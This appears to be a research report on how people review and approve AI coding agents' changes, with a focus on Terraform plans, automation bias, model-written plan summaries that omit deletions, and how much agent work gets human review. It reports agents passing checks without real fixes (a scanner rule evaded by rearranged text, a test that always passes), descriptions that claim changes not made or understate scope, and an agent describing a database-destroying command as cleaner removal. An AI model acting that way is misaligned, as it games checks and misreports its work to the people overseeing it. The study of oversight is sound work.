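In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on automation bias and on complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. They concluded that both affect experts as well as beginners, and that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for people's attention. They also described people who looked at readings that contradicted an automated aid but still followed the aid, as if they had not taken the readings in. A reviewer who opens the plan may therefore still miss what it shows.

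### Whether training or accountability helped

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Half the groups saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid. Some students were told that they could check the instructions, and others that they had to. Some also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

Neither the prompt nor a second person made a difference, and telling students that they must verify had no significant effect. A short lesson about the two errors reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not affect omission errors. This is discouraging for approvers, because passed checks can lead to omission errors, where a reviewer misses a problem that the automation did not flag.

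The result for pairs is also a reason not to assume that two approvers are twice as good as one. But the paired students shared a screen, and one of them also had to solve multiplication problems, so the result may not apply to approvers who read the plan separately.

The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. In a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who had to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer errors. Recording an approver's name may therefore do little unless the approver expects somebody to ask how they reached the decision.

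### What an approval rate can show

The high approval rates that the FCA found at change boards did not prove careless reading, and the same is true of individual reviewers. If 1% of changes are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Suppose a team proposes 1,000 changes, of which ten are harmful, and four reviewers each judge them all:

| Reviewer | Changes approved | Harmful changes stopped | Harmless changes refused |
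| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes no mistakes | 990 | 10 | 0 |
| Reads nothing and approves everything | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses ten changes at random | 990 | probably none | about 10 |
| Reads carefully and is easily worried | 950 | 8 | 42 |

The perfect reviewer and the reviewer who refuses at random have the same approval rate. The reviewer with the lowest rate misses two harmful changes.

In general, let *p* be the share of changes that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful changes that the reviewer stops, and *f* the share of harmless changes that the reviewer refuses. Then:

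approval rate = 1 − *ps* − (1 − *p*)*f*

If 1% of changes are harmful (*p* = 1%) and a reviewer refuses no harmless ones, a reviewer who stops 90% of harmful changes approves 99.1% of all changes. If the same reviewer becomes so careless that they stop only 10%, the approval rate rises only to 99.9%, even though they now stop one harmful change per 1,000 changes reviewed instead of nine. The approval rate also rises if agents improve and *p* falls, or if the reviewer refuses fewer harmless changes.

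The company needs to know *s*, which is hard to measure from ordinary records. Incidents reveal only the harmful changes that reviewers approved. To count the harmful changes they refused, someone has to judge what each refused change would have done.

### Code review after automated testing arrives

Continuous integration, or CI, means running automated checks on every proposed change. Its supporters expected it to free reviewers for harder problems. Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020) tested this in *The silent helper*, a study of 685 GitHub projects that had adopted the CI service Travis CI. After adoption, developers discussed pull requests less, but there was no corresponding drop in how often they updated them, so they seemed to be doing the same amount of work with less discussion.

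Less discussion could mean that automated checks now catch problems reviewers used to point out, such as code that doesn't compile. It could also mean that reviewers look less closely. Cassee and colleagues counted discussion rather than missed faults, so their result fits both explanations. A study of code review bots, which post automated comments on pull requests, also found less communication after projects adopted a bot. Pull requests closed sooner too, and It Will Never Work in Theory's *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2021) suggests that this left less time for comments.

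*Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, reviewers discussed defects in test code and ways to improve it even less. This is a more worrying sign. A passed check is only as reliable as the tests behind it, so tests are a poor place to cut back on review.

Other evidence suggests that passed checks attract reviewers. *Impact of Continuous Integration on Code Reviews* (2018) found that changes were more likely to draw new review activity after their automated builds passed. Developers quoted in *The Impact of a Continuous Integration Service on the Delivery Time* (2023) say that automated checks let them concentrate on logic, security and design, and one says that their team does not start reviewing until the checks pass. Dividing the work this way is sensible if reviewers do concentrate on those things.

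An experiment could settle whether passed checks make reviewers less careful by showing them the same faulty changes with and without a green tick, but none appears to have been published. The closest is *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), in which 29 professional developers carried out 72 reviews, some of them starting from an automatically generated review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that developers given a generated review looked at different parts of the code and found more low-severity issues but not more high-severity ones. It also reports that they saved no time and felt no more confident. The experiment shows that automated output can change where reviewers look, though a list of problems is a different signal from a green tick.

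Developers say they are harder to reassure when an AI wrote the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Respondents were less likely to accept test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written ones, while 55.2% counted their own reasoning through critical cases as sufficient, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. If they were still uncertain, 43.9% would block an AI-written pull request, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

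The pilots also gave careful answers on a questionnaire after shutting down a working engine. The same paper summarises an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed code revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no detectable effect on their decisions, but they accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

A passed test may also be no evidence that a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes in which coding agents tried to make slow code faster. One agent added a test that required the code to finish within 100 milliseconds, but the old code already took only about 0.041 milliseconds per call, so the test would have passed even if the agent had improved nothing. Such tests do not seem to have made reviewers more likely to approve a fix, since projects accepted 55% of fixes that changed tests and 58% of those that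 did not.

### Repeat reviewers of agents' work

The most direct evidence on habituation to coding agents comes from Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub during a seven-month period in 2025, which gave them 11,429 reviews. They put each person's reviews in order and divided them into tenths:

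| Measure | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

GitHub lets reviewers comment without approving or requesting changes, and more than half of these reviews were only comments, so the low approval rates do not mean that reviewers rejected most of the agents' work. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers between the first and second halves of their reviews, fell for 28% and did not change for 20%.

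Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' work was good, been overloaded, or become habituated and inspected less closely. Yu and colleagues favour habituation under a growing workload, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers who had only gained justified trust would have approved more but inspected just as thoroughly.

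But the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers inspect a change. A reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong will approve the change without comment, so better code would produce the same pattern. The study did not directly measure code quality, and the agents were updated during the period, as the paper acknowledges.

Its other comparisons narrow the possible explanations but don't settle the question. Pull requests did not get smaller, but their quality could still have improved. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. Better agents would explain this pattern as well as habituation to agents would. A statistical model linked the rise in approval of agent-written pull requests to each reviewer's experience rather than to the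 date, but reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The median time from opening a pull request to reviewing it rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This includes waiting time, so the increase suggests longer queues but does not show how long reviewers spent reading.

A follow-up on the same data further weakens the case for habituation. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, analysed the wording of 10,104 comments, which might have become vaguer if reviewers were paying less attention. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments stayed about the same length, mentioned files and line numbers about as often, and were about as likely to ask for something specific. Habituation is still possible, because a reviewer who skips a file leaves no comment to analyse. A company therefore could not rely on vague comments as an early warning.

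In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite trend. The share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026.

Both findings can be true, because one is about how many changes get reviewed and the other is about what experienced reviewers do in each review. The periods they cover also barely overlap. Suppose agents propose 100 harmful changes. If people review half of all changes and stop 60% of the harmful ones they review, they stop 30. If they later review 86% of changes but have become less careful and stop only 40% of the harmful ones they review, they stop about 34, slightly more than before even though each review is less reliable.

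### What a pass means for Terraform

*TerraProbe* shows how much a pass can leave open when a model repairs infrastructure code. Its researchers gave models Terraform files with a fault reported by Checkov, an open-source security scanner, and asked for a minimal fix. They then ran several checks on each of 96 repairs. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were as follows:

| Check | Repairs that passed | What a pass establishes |
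| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkov, for the reported fault | 83.3% | the scanner no longer reports that fault |
| Checkov, for all its rules | 10.4% | the scanner reports no fault at all |
| `terraform validate` | 90.6% | the files are valid Terraform |
| `terraform plan` | 39.6% | Terraform can compute a plan |

Eighty repairs cleared the reported fault but only 38 produced a plan, so at least 42 cleared the fault without producing one. A reviewer who sees that the fault has gone might therefore wrongly assume that the change works.

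Missing dependencies, rather than the models, caused some of these failures. Terraform could not load what many of the real-world files depended on, so those files could not produce a plan in the test environment even before the repair. When the researchers supplied some of the missing dependencies, the number of real-world repairs with a plan they could compare rose from 14 to 45 out of 68. The models are also old now, and each had one attempt, with no chance to run the plan and correct its mistakes. Current agents would probably do much better on this measure.

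Some repairs passed the check for the reported fault and produced a plan without fixing anything. Of the 14 real-world repairs that the researchers could first compare, ten left the security problem in place. Nine of the ten involved the same Checkov rule, about permissions that apply to every resource. The model had rearranged the text so that the rule no longer matched it, but the permission was as broad as before. The paper calls these "deceptive fixes", a name that describes the result, not any intention. Because almost all of them involve one rule, they don't show how common the problem is.

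Running all of Checkov's rules raised a new finding in nine of those ten cases. But about 90% of all the repairs failed the full scan, and a team that sees nearly every change fail would soon learn to ignore the result.

Even a successful plan in this study doesn't show whether a repair would delete a resource. The researchers never applied any changes and had no live cloud resources, so Terraform had no existing database to replace. The repairs they judged correct included one for Checkov's rule against unencrypted RDS storage, the same fault as in the order database.

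### Remedies that force attention

In a survey of developers reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% said they often worried that overreliance on AI would make reviews shallower. Respondents offered helpful strategies for the other severe problems with AI review, but none for this one.

Teams could have reviewers judge a change before they see the check results. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice, including asking for their own decision first. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. The task was choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so the effect on Terraform reviewers is uncertain.

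Hiding the tick for passed checks is pointless if the reviewer knows that only passing changes reach the queue. A team could let the validator reject broken files before review, since nobody needs to judge those, but hold back the security scan and any automated review until the approver has recorded a decision on the plan. The approver could then revise that decision after seeing the results. This takes some extra time, because people will read a few changes that the scanner would have rejected.

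Asking for a reason can help if the reason depends on what is on the screen. Skitka's "Verify" prompt, which students could satisfy without looking at anything, failed. In 2013, Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues trained people to expect a harmless pop-up box, then put critical information in a part of it that had previously been useless. People who could not proceed until they had attended to that part were two to three times more likely to make an informed decision. For a Terraform plan, the approval form could require the approver to type the name of each database the plan will destroy and say where its data will go. The form should ask only when the plan destroys something that holds data, because if it asks about every change, approvers will soon paste in a standard sentence.

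Of these remedies, only planting faults, as in the experiment proposed for real plans, also measures the share of harmful changes that approvers stop. If a team plants 50 harmful plans over a year and approvers stop 40, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. This estimate is imprecise but far more informative than an approval rate. A test for automation bias should use planted changes that pass every automated check.

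Planting faults may also make people more careful. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey found that people who had experienced an aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only heard that it could fail. The first group still did not check everything they should have. This suggests that companies could show new approvers a harmful plan that passed every check, instead of only warning them that such plans exist.

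Rotating reviewers is a popular proposal, but it has not been tested for code review. Yu and colleagues recommend it so that no single person reviews too much of an agent's work, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends moving people between tasks and having them regularly work without AI. Rotation could interrupt habituation, but it also replaces an approver who knows the order database with one who does not. A team could limit this loss of knowledge by rotating among people who already work on the same system.

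Yu and colleagues also suggest auditing reviewers who approve many changes in a row. Long runs are less suspicious when harmful changes are rare. If 1% of changes are harmful, a perfect reviewer has about a 37% chance of approving any given 100 in a row. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes a better warning sign, review time that does not increase as the work becomes more complex. An approver who spends 30 seconds on both a five-entry plan and a 340-entry plan is probably not reading the long one, whatever their approval rate.

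## Whether model-written summaries report what will be destroyed

An approver who opens a pull request usually sees a short summary of the change before any plan. An agent may have written it as the pull request description, or a model inside a deployment tool may have written it as a plan summary. If the summary leaves out a deletion, an approver who relies on it will miss the deletion, whether they review every change or only the dangerous ones.

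A model that has read only the diff cannot report that Terraform will delete the order database, because the diff does not show whether that database already exists. This is true even if the model learned in training that AWS cannot encrypt an existing database. The plan contains the words "must be replaced", but a model that has read it may still leave them out of its summary.

### What the model reads

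GitHub's *Application card* explains how Copilot drafts a pull request summary on request, and GitLab offers a similar feature. Neither feature gives the model the infrastructure plan. GitHub's chat assistant also reads the comments on a pull request, according to *Copilot Chat improvements for pull requests* (2026), so it may see the plan if another tool has posted it there.

Deployment tools usually start from the plan. env zero's *AI Powered Summaries & Error Insights* describes a "Summarize" button that produces a summary of the most important changes. In *Introducing AI Mate*, Martius and Nazareth present Terramate's assistant as an aid for developers who are not infrastructure experts. Terrateam's *AI Integrations* provides sample scripts that send plan results to a model and post the reply on the pull request. Pulumi's *Neo code reviews* describes an assistant that reads the preview,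 Pulumi's equivalent of a plan, and comments on the change.

The companies' own pages give these details:

| Tool | What the model reads | What the page says about errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GitHub Copilot summary | the diff, except files with more than 400 changed lines | users should check the summary before publishing it |
| GitLab Duo description | the diff | nothing about accuracy, but the feature is in beta |
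| env zero | the plan file, logs, and variables with secrets hidden | nothing about accuracy |
| Terramate, according to Martius and Nazareth | plan files and logs with sensitive values removed | the company cannot guarantee full accuracy |
| Terrateam sample scripts | the plan results, with advice to shorten long ones | nothing about accuracy |
| Pulumi Neo | the diff, the preview and the current infrastructure | users should report what it misses |

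Pulumi argues that ordinary code review agents cannot reliably predict the effect of an infrastructure change, because they don't have access to the preview or the current state of the cloud. Neo has access to both, but by default it skips pull requests opened by bots, so it may not comment on a change from an agent with its own bot account unless somebody asks it to.

Some vendors suggest that a summary can replace much of the reading. Digger's *AI Summaries*, which describes an invitation-only feature, gives the example of a module update that produces 20 plans, where the reviewer "only needs to read the summary and glance through all the plans". *AI Summary in your GitHub PR comments* (Osterman, 2026) makes a similar case for Atmos Pro, whose optional summary covers every component that a pull request affects. The summary appears in the same comment as a table of components and their status.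 *Atmos AI Chat* (Osterman, 2026) shows a warning that the company's separate chat assistant can make mistakes.

HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, does not appear to have a built-in equivalent. The company's *Changelog* lists none between May 2025 and mid-November 2026. Customers can add one as a run task, an outside service that HCP Terraform calls during a run. Truth in IT, a technology video site, describes one called Terraform Plan Analyzer, which takes 15 to 30 seconds and usually runs between the plan and the apply. HashiCorp's *Terracotta AI* lists another from a partner company.

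Spacelift's *Run summaries* describes summaries of failed or stopped runs, which help with repairs more than with approvals. In the request *Better AI review for Terraform/OpenTofu*, a Spacelift customer asked for an assistant that would also check whether the plan matches the code changes in the pull request. Spacelift marked the request as rejected, though an employee replied that AI review of infrastructure changes was now part of a wider investment.

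Most of the warnings are general, but Scalr's *How to Review AI-Generated Terraform Code* tells reviewers to check the plan itself for anything destructive, because a summary can omit "the one attribute that makes a replacement dangerous". Scalr, another company that sells Terraform automation, gives no figures for how often this happens.

### How a deletion drops out

The deletion may be in a part of the plan that the model doesn't receive. Terrateam advises users to truncate large plans and gives 30,000 characters as the default limit. The 340-entry plan with the order database would have about 136,000 characters, at ten lines per entry and 40 characters per line. A script that kept only the beginning would send the model about 75 entries. In this plan a shared module defines the database, so its address begins with `module.` and comes after every address that begins with `aws_`. Terraform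 prints the totals line last, so the model would not receive "9 to destroy" either. Its summary could accurately describe 75 harmless tag updates and omit the deletion of the database.

Current models can read far more than 30,000 characters, so a team can usually raise the limit. But length may still matter. Martius and Nazareth report that Terramate's summaries are more accurate for smaller stacks, which are separately deployed parts of a system. Two of Terrateam's sample scripts also limit the reply to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, and include an instruction to be concise. Their prompts call for risks and anything that deserves attention, but not specifically for deletions, so the model selects which of the 340 entries to mention.

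A model can also describe a replacement as an update, perhaps because the encryption setting itself is marked with `~`. The summary "changes `storage_encrypted` from false to true" describes the setting correctly but omits that the database will be replaced.

A summary of a long plan can be accurate without naming what will be deleted. "Replaces nine resources as part of the release" is true of the 340-entry plan, but it groups the database with the eight harmless container definitions. Words such as "cleanup" can also obscure a deletion. At DataTalks.Club, the agent told Grigorev that Terraform could remove the resources more cleanly, which accurately described `terraform destroy` but did not mention the course database.

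Pull request descriptions often repeat the purpose of a change. Opening the pull request usually starts the Terraform plan, so an agent that hasn't already run a plan writes the description before Terraform has computed what the change will destroy. If a deployment tool later gives the description and the plan to a model to summarize, the model may adopt the agent's account of the change. Leaving out the description would avoid this, but the model would then know less about what the agent intended.

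Finally, a correct summary can become outdated. GitHub does not refresh a Copilot summary when the pull request changes, so a user has to request a new one. A summary of the speculative plan on a pull request can also become outdated if Terraform computes another plan after the merge. If a colleague changes the shared database module in between, the summary may describe an update to the database while the new plan replaces it.

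### Two summaries of the order database

For the one-line change that encrypts the order database, a model might write this:

> This change enables encryption at rest for the `orders` database, as the security policy requires. It updates the storage settings of one resource and changes nothing else.

A faithful summary of the same plan would be:

> **This change deletes the `orders` database and creates an empty one in its place.** Turning on encryption forces the replacement. The plan has no step to copy the data. Before approving, the reviewer needs to confirm that a recent backup exists and will survive the deletion.

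The important difference is in the words in bold. In the first summary, only "updates" is wrong, because the plan's totals line has "0 to change". The summary states the purpose correctly, and it is also correct that the plan affects nothing else.

A summary can be accurate and still mislead. "Encrypts the `orders` database (1 added, 1 destroyed)" matches the plan exactly and would pass a check for false statements, but the approver has to work out that the destroyed resource is the database that holds the orders. A useful test is therefore whether the summary names the resource and includes a plain statement that Terraform will delete it.

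### How often agents' descriptions are wrong

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. The pull requests came from GitHub projects with more than 100 stars. A program gave each description a score between 0 and 1:

score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

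The scope part measures whether the length of the description fits the amount of changed code. The file part measures whether the change includes the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests. The task part measures whether the wording fits the type of work, such as a bug fix. The researchers judged 600 pull requests by hand and used the results to set a threshold of 0.61. They called descriptions that scored below it highly inconsistent.

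By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were highly inconsistent. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. The rate for Claude Code, 0.9%, is based on two cases out of 220.

The program found only about 55% of the descriptions that people had judged misaligned (recall 0.548), and about a quarter of those it flagged were false alarms (precision 0.742). If both rates held for the whole collection, about 550 pull requests (406 × 0.742 ÷ 0.548), or 2.4%, would have misaligned descriptions. This estimate is rough because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores. The count also excludes descriptions that were only partly wrong.

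To study the kinds of error, the researchers classified 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by hand:

| Error | Share of the 432 |
| --- | --- |
| Claims a change that the agent did not make | 45.4% |
| Understates the scope of the change | 22.0% |
| Placeholder or incomplete text | 18.8% |
| Other types | 13.8% |

Of these errors, understating the scope of a change is the closest to omitting a deletion. It was the most common error in refactoring, at 40.5%. This is a problem in infrastructure work because renaming a resource or moving it into a module can make Terraform delete it.

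Projects accepted only 28.3% of the 406 pull requests flagged for highly inconsistent descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the others, which suggests that reviewers notice some of the problems. But much of this gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the flagged pull requests and had 3.4% of them accepted. Many of those may have been visibly unfinished, since Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to look for empty diffs and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". For the other four agents, projects accepted most of the flagged pull requests (about 62%, compared with 82% of the rest), though some of the flags were false alarms.

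Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared samples of 647 agent-written and 571 human-written pull requests. A commit message describes one saved set of edits, while a pull request description covers all the commits in the request. Agents' commit messages had a higher median similarity to the code than people's (0.72 against 0.68), but their pull request descriptions scored slightly lower (0.86 against 0.88).

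The difference for whole pull requests is small, and the measure compares the description with the commit messages rather than with the code, so a description that omits a change could still score well if the commit messages omit it too. Pham and Ghaleb acknowledge that similarity may not capture factual correctness. The agents' pull requests in their study date from December 2024 to July 2025, and Gong and colleagues used the same dataset, so current agents may write better descriptions.

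Better descriptions might still omit deletions that appear only in the plan. "Enables encryption at rest" accurately describes the one-line diff, and either study would probably count it as consistent.

### Measuring omitted deletions

Neither study compared a summary with a Terraform plan, so neither shows how often plan summaries omit deletions. A direct test would be fairly easy, because the JSON version of each plan already lists the planned deletions.

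Researchers could collect 300 plans that each delete or replace one resource that holds data. The plans would vary in length, and the deletion or replacement would appear near the beginning of some and near the end of others. Each deployment tool would summarise every plan twice, once with a pull request description that mentions only the purpose of the change and once without one. The researchers would repeat some of the runs because the wording of a model's summary varies.

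Two people would then sort the summaries into four groups by how they describe the deletion: as Terraform deleting a named resource, as an update, only in a general phrase, or not at all. If a tool omitted no deletions in 300 independent plans, the 95% upper confidence limit on its omission rate would still be about 1%. That rate may be acceptable when the resource is a web server, but not when it is a company's only copy of its orders.

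A second experiment would have to measure the effect on approvers. Let *c* be the share of harmful deletions they catch with the plan alone, *a* the share they catch when a summary reports the deletion, and *b* the share they catch when it does not. If summaries omit a share *q* of the deletions, they help overall when:

(1 − *q*)*a* + *qb* > *c*

Suppose, with invented figures, that approvers catch 70% of deletions with the plan alone, 95% with a faithful summary and 30% with a summary that omits the deletion. If summaries omitted 2% of deletions, approvers would catch about 94% overall. Summaries would help on balance as long as they omitted less than about 38% of deletions.

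This is a serious argument for using summaries even when they are imperfect. The flight simulator's aid was also useful overall despite its omissions. But the average could still hide a problem if models omit deletions mostly from long or unusual plans, where approvers most need help.

### A deletion list written by a program

A company does not have to accept any omissions of this kind. The plan's JSON lists the actions for every resource, so a short program can print the deletions without interpreting anything. This one uses `jq`, a common tool for reading JSON:

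```
terraform show -json saved.tfplan | jq -r '
  .resource_changes[]
  | select(.change.actions | index("delete"))
  | "\(.change.actions | join(", then ")): \(.address)"'
```

For the one-line change that encrypts the order database, where the resource is not in a module, it prints:

```
delete, then create: aws_db_instance.orders
```

The program always gives the same output for the same plan, and neither the pull request description nor the length of the plan affects it. For the 340-entry plan it would print nine lines, including the order database's longer address, which begins with `module.`. The company could put resources that hold data at the top of the output.

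The deployment tool should show this list above anything a model has written. The model could then explain each entry but not edit, merge or remove entries. For the order database, it might add that the encryption setting forces the replacement and that AWS offers a safe procedure using a snapshot. If that explanation is wrong, the approver still sees the deletion in the list.

The tool also has to produce a new list for every new plan and tie the approval to that plan. Scalr likewise recommends that an approval apply to a specific saved plan or run rather than to the branch. If nothing will be deleted, the tool should print "Terraform will delete no resources", because otherwise an approver cannot tell whether the list is empty or the program failed to run.

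If the program that lists deletions fails, the apply should stop. Terrateam advises letting deployments continue when its AI scripts fail, so that an outage at the model's provider does not block them. That is sensible for an optional explanation, but a team that treats its deletion list the same way could fail to notice when the list is missing.

HashiCorp's hosted service can show the number of additions, changes and deletions among a pull request's checks on GitHub. But *Github webhook not displaying the TFC plan result to the PR status* explains that these numbers do not appear if the organisation combines its status checks into one. Even when they appear, "1 to destroy" does not identify the resource, which could be a database.

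A team could also check the author's description against the list. Scalr recommends an automatic stop when a plan replaces something the description does not mention. A program can enforce this by searching the description for each address on the list. An agent could satisfy the check by pasting in the addresses, but the description would then at least name what Terraform will delete. A failed check might also lead the agent to correct the change before anyone reviews it.

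### What the list cannot supply

The list does not show why a deletion matters. A disused test database and the company's only record of its orders would appear as almost identical lines. Reviewers' main difficulty is already understanding the reasons for a change and its context, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). A model can help by finding the services that connect to a database, the ticket that requested the change or the date of the last backup. The approver should be able to open the underlying records, because a summary that wrongly reports a recent backup could be more dangerous than one that does not mention backups.

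Some of what the approver needs to know may not be written down anywhere, such as that the finance team has recently been using a "test" database. If a model can't explain a deletion from records, it is more useful for it to write a question for the owner than to guess, because a plausible guess could persuade the approver to stop asking.

The list can also miss destruction that Terraform does not record as the deletion of a resource. Terraform records a shorter retention period for a log store as an update in place, but the cloud provider then deletes the older logs. A new rule that removes stored files after 30 days appears in the plan as a creation. Scalr warns that Terraform actions, which can trigger operations in other systems, may not appear among the resource changes. The program therefore needs extra rules for retention periods, file expiry and actions, and somebody has to keep adding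 to them. A model that reads the whole plan may notice a case that nobody has written a rule for, so its summary is still worth including below the list.

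## Whether human review keeps pace with the volume of agent changes

A reliable list of what a plan will delete makes the plan quicker to review, but agents can still propose changes faster than most teams can read them. A company that wants a person to approve every change may then have to choose between slower delivery and shorter reviews.

### Growth in agents' infrastructure work

Barrak and colleagues sorted 349,156 infrastructure pull requests, opened on GitHub between January 2025 and May 2026, into those from people, simple bots and agents. Before May 2025, fewer than 100 a month showed traces of an agent. In May 2026, 8,057 did, about 23% of that month's total. The monthly total almost tripled over the period, from 12,700 to 35,400, so agents account for roughly a third of the growth. Their real share may be larger, because the study attributes a pull request to a person if the agent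 that opened it left no trace.

Agents' changes are also much bigger than people's:

| Who made the change | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Median files changed | Merged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 199,343 | 71 | 4 | 78.9% |
| Agents, undisclosed | 27,842 | 302 | 8 | 87.4% |
| Agents, disclosed | 10,779 | 247 | 7 | 76.3% |
| Simple bots | 111,192 | 26 | 1 | 51.8% |

"Undisclosed" means that another account, usually a developer's, opened the pull request, and only traces in the commits revealed the agent.

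Reviewers in the Cisco study began to find few defects when they read 400 lines an hour. At that speed, the median human change takes about 11 minutes to read and the median undisclosed agent change takes about 45. A careful merge approver also has to read the plan.

### Merge rates and the choice of repository

Maintainers merged undisclosed agent work more often than human work, but developers also use agents more in repositories that accept most changes from anyone. In repositories with undisclosed agent work, maintainers merged 86.2% of people's pull requests, compared with 75.6% elsewhere. The higher merge rate for agent work therefore doesn't show that it is better or that maintainers barely look at it.

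When Barrak and colleagues compared changes within the same repository, allowing for size, tool and month, the difference reversed. Maintainers merged undisclosed agent work 4.0 percentage points less often than human work, and disclosed agent work 10.4 points less often.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose maintainers merge 92% of people's changes and 88% of agents' in a lenient repository, but 70% and 66% in a strict one. If people send half their changes to each repository, 81% of their changes are merged. If agents send 90% of theirs to the lenient one, about 86% are merged. Agents have the higher merge rate overall, despite a lower rate in each repository, because they send more of their changes to the lenient one.

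The lower rate within repositories might mean reviewers are catching faulty agent work, but there is little direct evidence of this. Of the undisclosed agent pull requests that closed without a merge, maintainers had explicitly rejected only about 3%. Another 22% had been replaced by a newer pull request, and 54% had closed for no clear reason.

A merge also doesn't show that anybody reviewed the change. No published study appears to have measured how often people review agents' infrastructure changes, so the evidence comes from program code in general.

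### Who reviews agents' code

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61.4% had no recorded review, 22.7% had comments only from AI reviewers, and about 16% had visible human participation.

They also compared agents' and people's pull requests in repositories that had both:

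| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI reviewers only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI reviewers | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

In these repositories, agents' pull requests were slightly more likely than people's to have a recorded review. People helped review 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of people's, but review by people without AI reviewers was much less common for agents' pull requests.

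On agents' pull requests, 26% of people's comments were commands to an agent, such as an instruction to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. Someone may give such a command after reading the code closely or after only seeing that a check had failed, so these percentages don't show how carefully people reviewed the code.

Agarwal and colleagues studied 2,860 repositories, and their results are more encouraging about coverage. By early 2026, the share of agents' merged changes that no person had reviewed had fallen from its mid-2025 high to about the steady rate for human work, 14%. But they also looked at who took part in each review. In the average project, over the whole period, the results were:

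| People who examined the merged change | Agents' changes | People's changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The share of agents' changes that had a reviewer other than the author depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the developer who gave it the task counts as an independent reviewer, and the share is 65.5%, compared with 48.0% for people's changes. If the developer is the author and the agent is a tool, the share for agents' changes drops to 25.4%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible.

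For infrastructure approval, the second reading is better because separation of duties requires approval from someone other than the developer who directed the agent. Self-review still has some value, because the developer knows what they asked for and may notice an unexpected deletion.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. About 80% of merged pull requests without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a minority of prolific contributors caused it.

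Independent human review was much less common for the 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. Fewer than 30% of their changes received it by 2026, down from about 50% in early 2024. In repositories that were active throughout, the fall was smaller, to about 40%. The researchers chose these accounts by volume rather than by AI use, so this is evidence that human review becomes less common when one account submits very many changes, whatever tool it uses.

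### Why the counts disagree

The share of agents' work that humans reviewed ranges from 16% to more than 70% in these studies, but much of the difference comes from what they counted. Duma and colleagues included unmerged pull requests, and treated a pull request without comments as unreviewed even if a maintainer had approved it. Bodkin and colleagues counted only merged changes, and on GitHub a formal review can be an approval without any comment.

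The data also cover different periods. Duma and colleagues used the same collection of agent pull requests as Gong and colleagues, which ends in July 2025, around when merging agents' work without review was most common. Weighting also affects the figures. In the 14% that Agarwal and colleagues report for human work, every pull request counts equally, whereas in the 30.5% from their project averages, a project with ten pull requests counts as much as one with a thousand.

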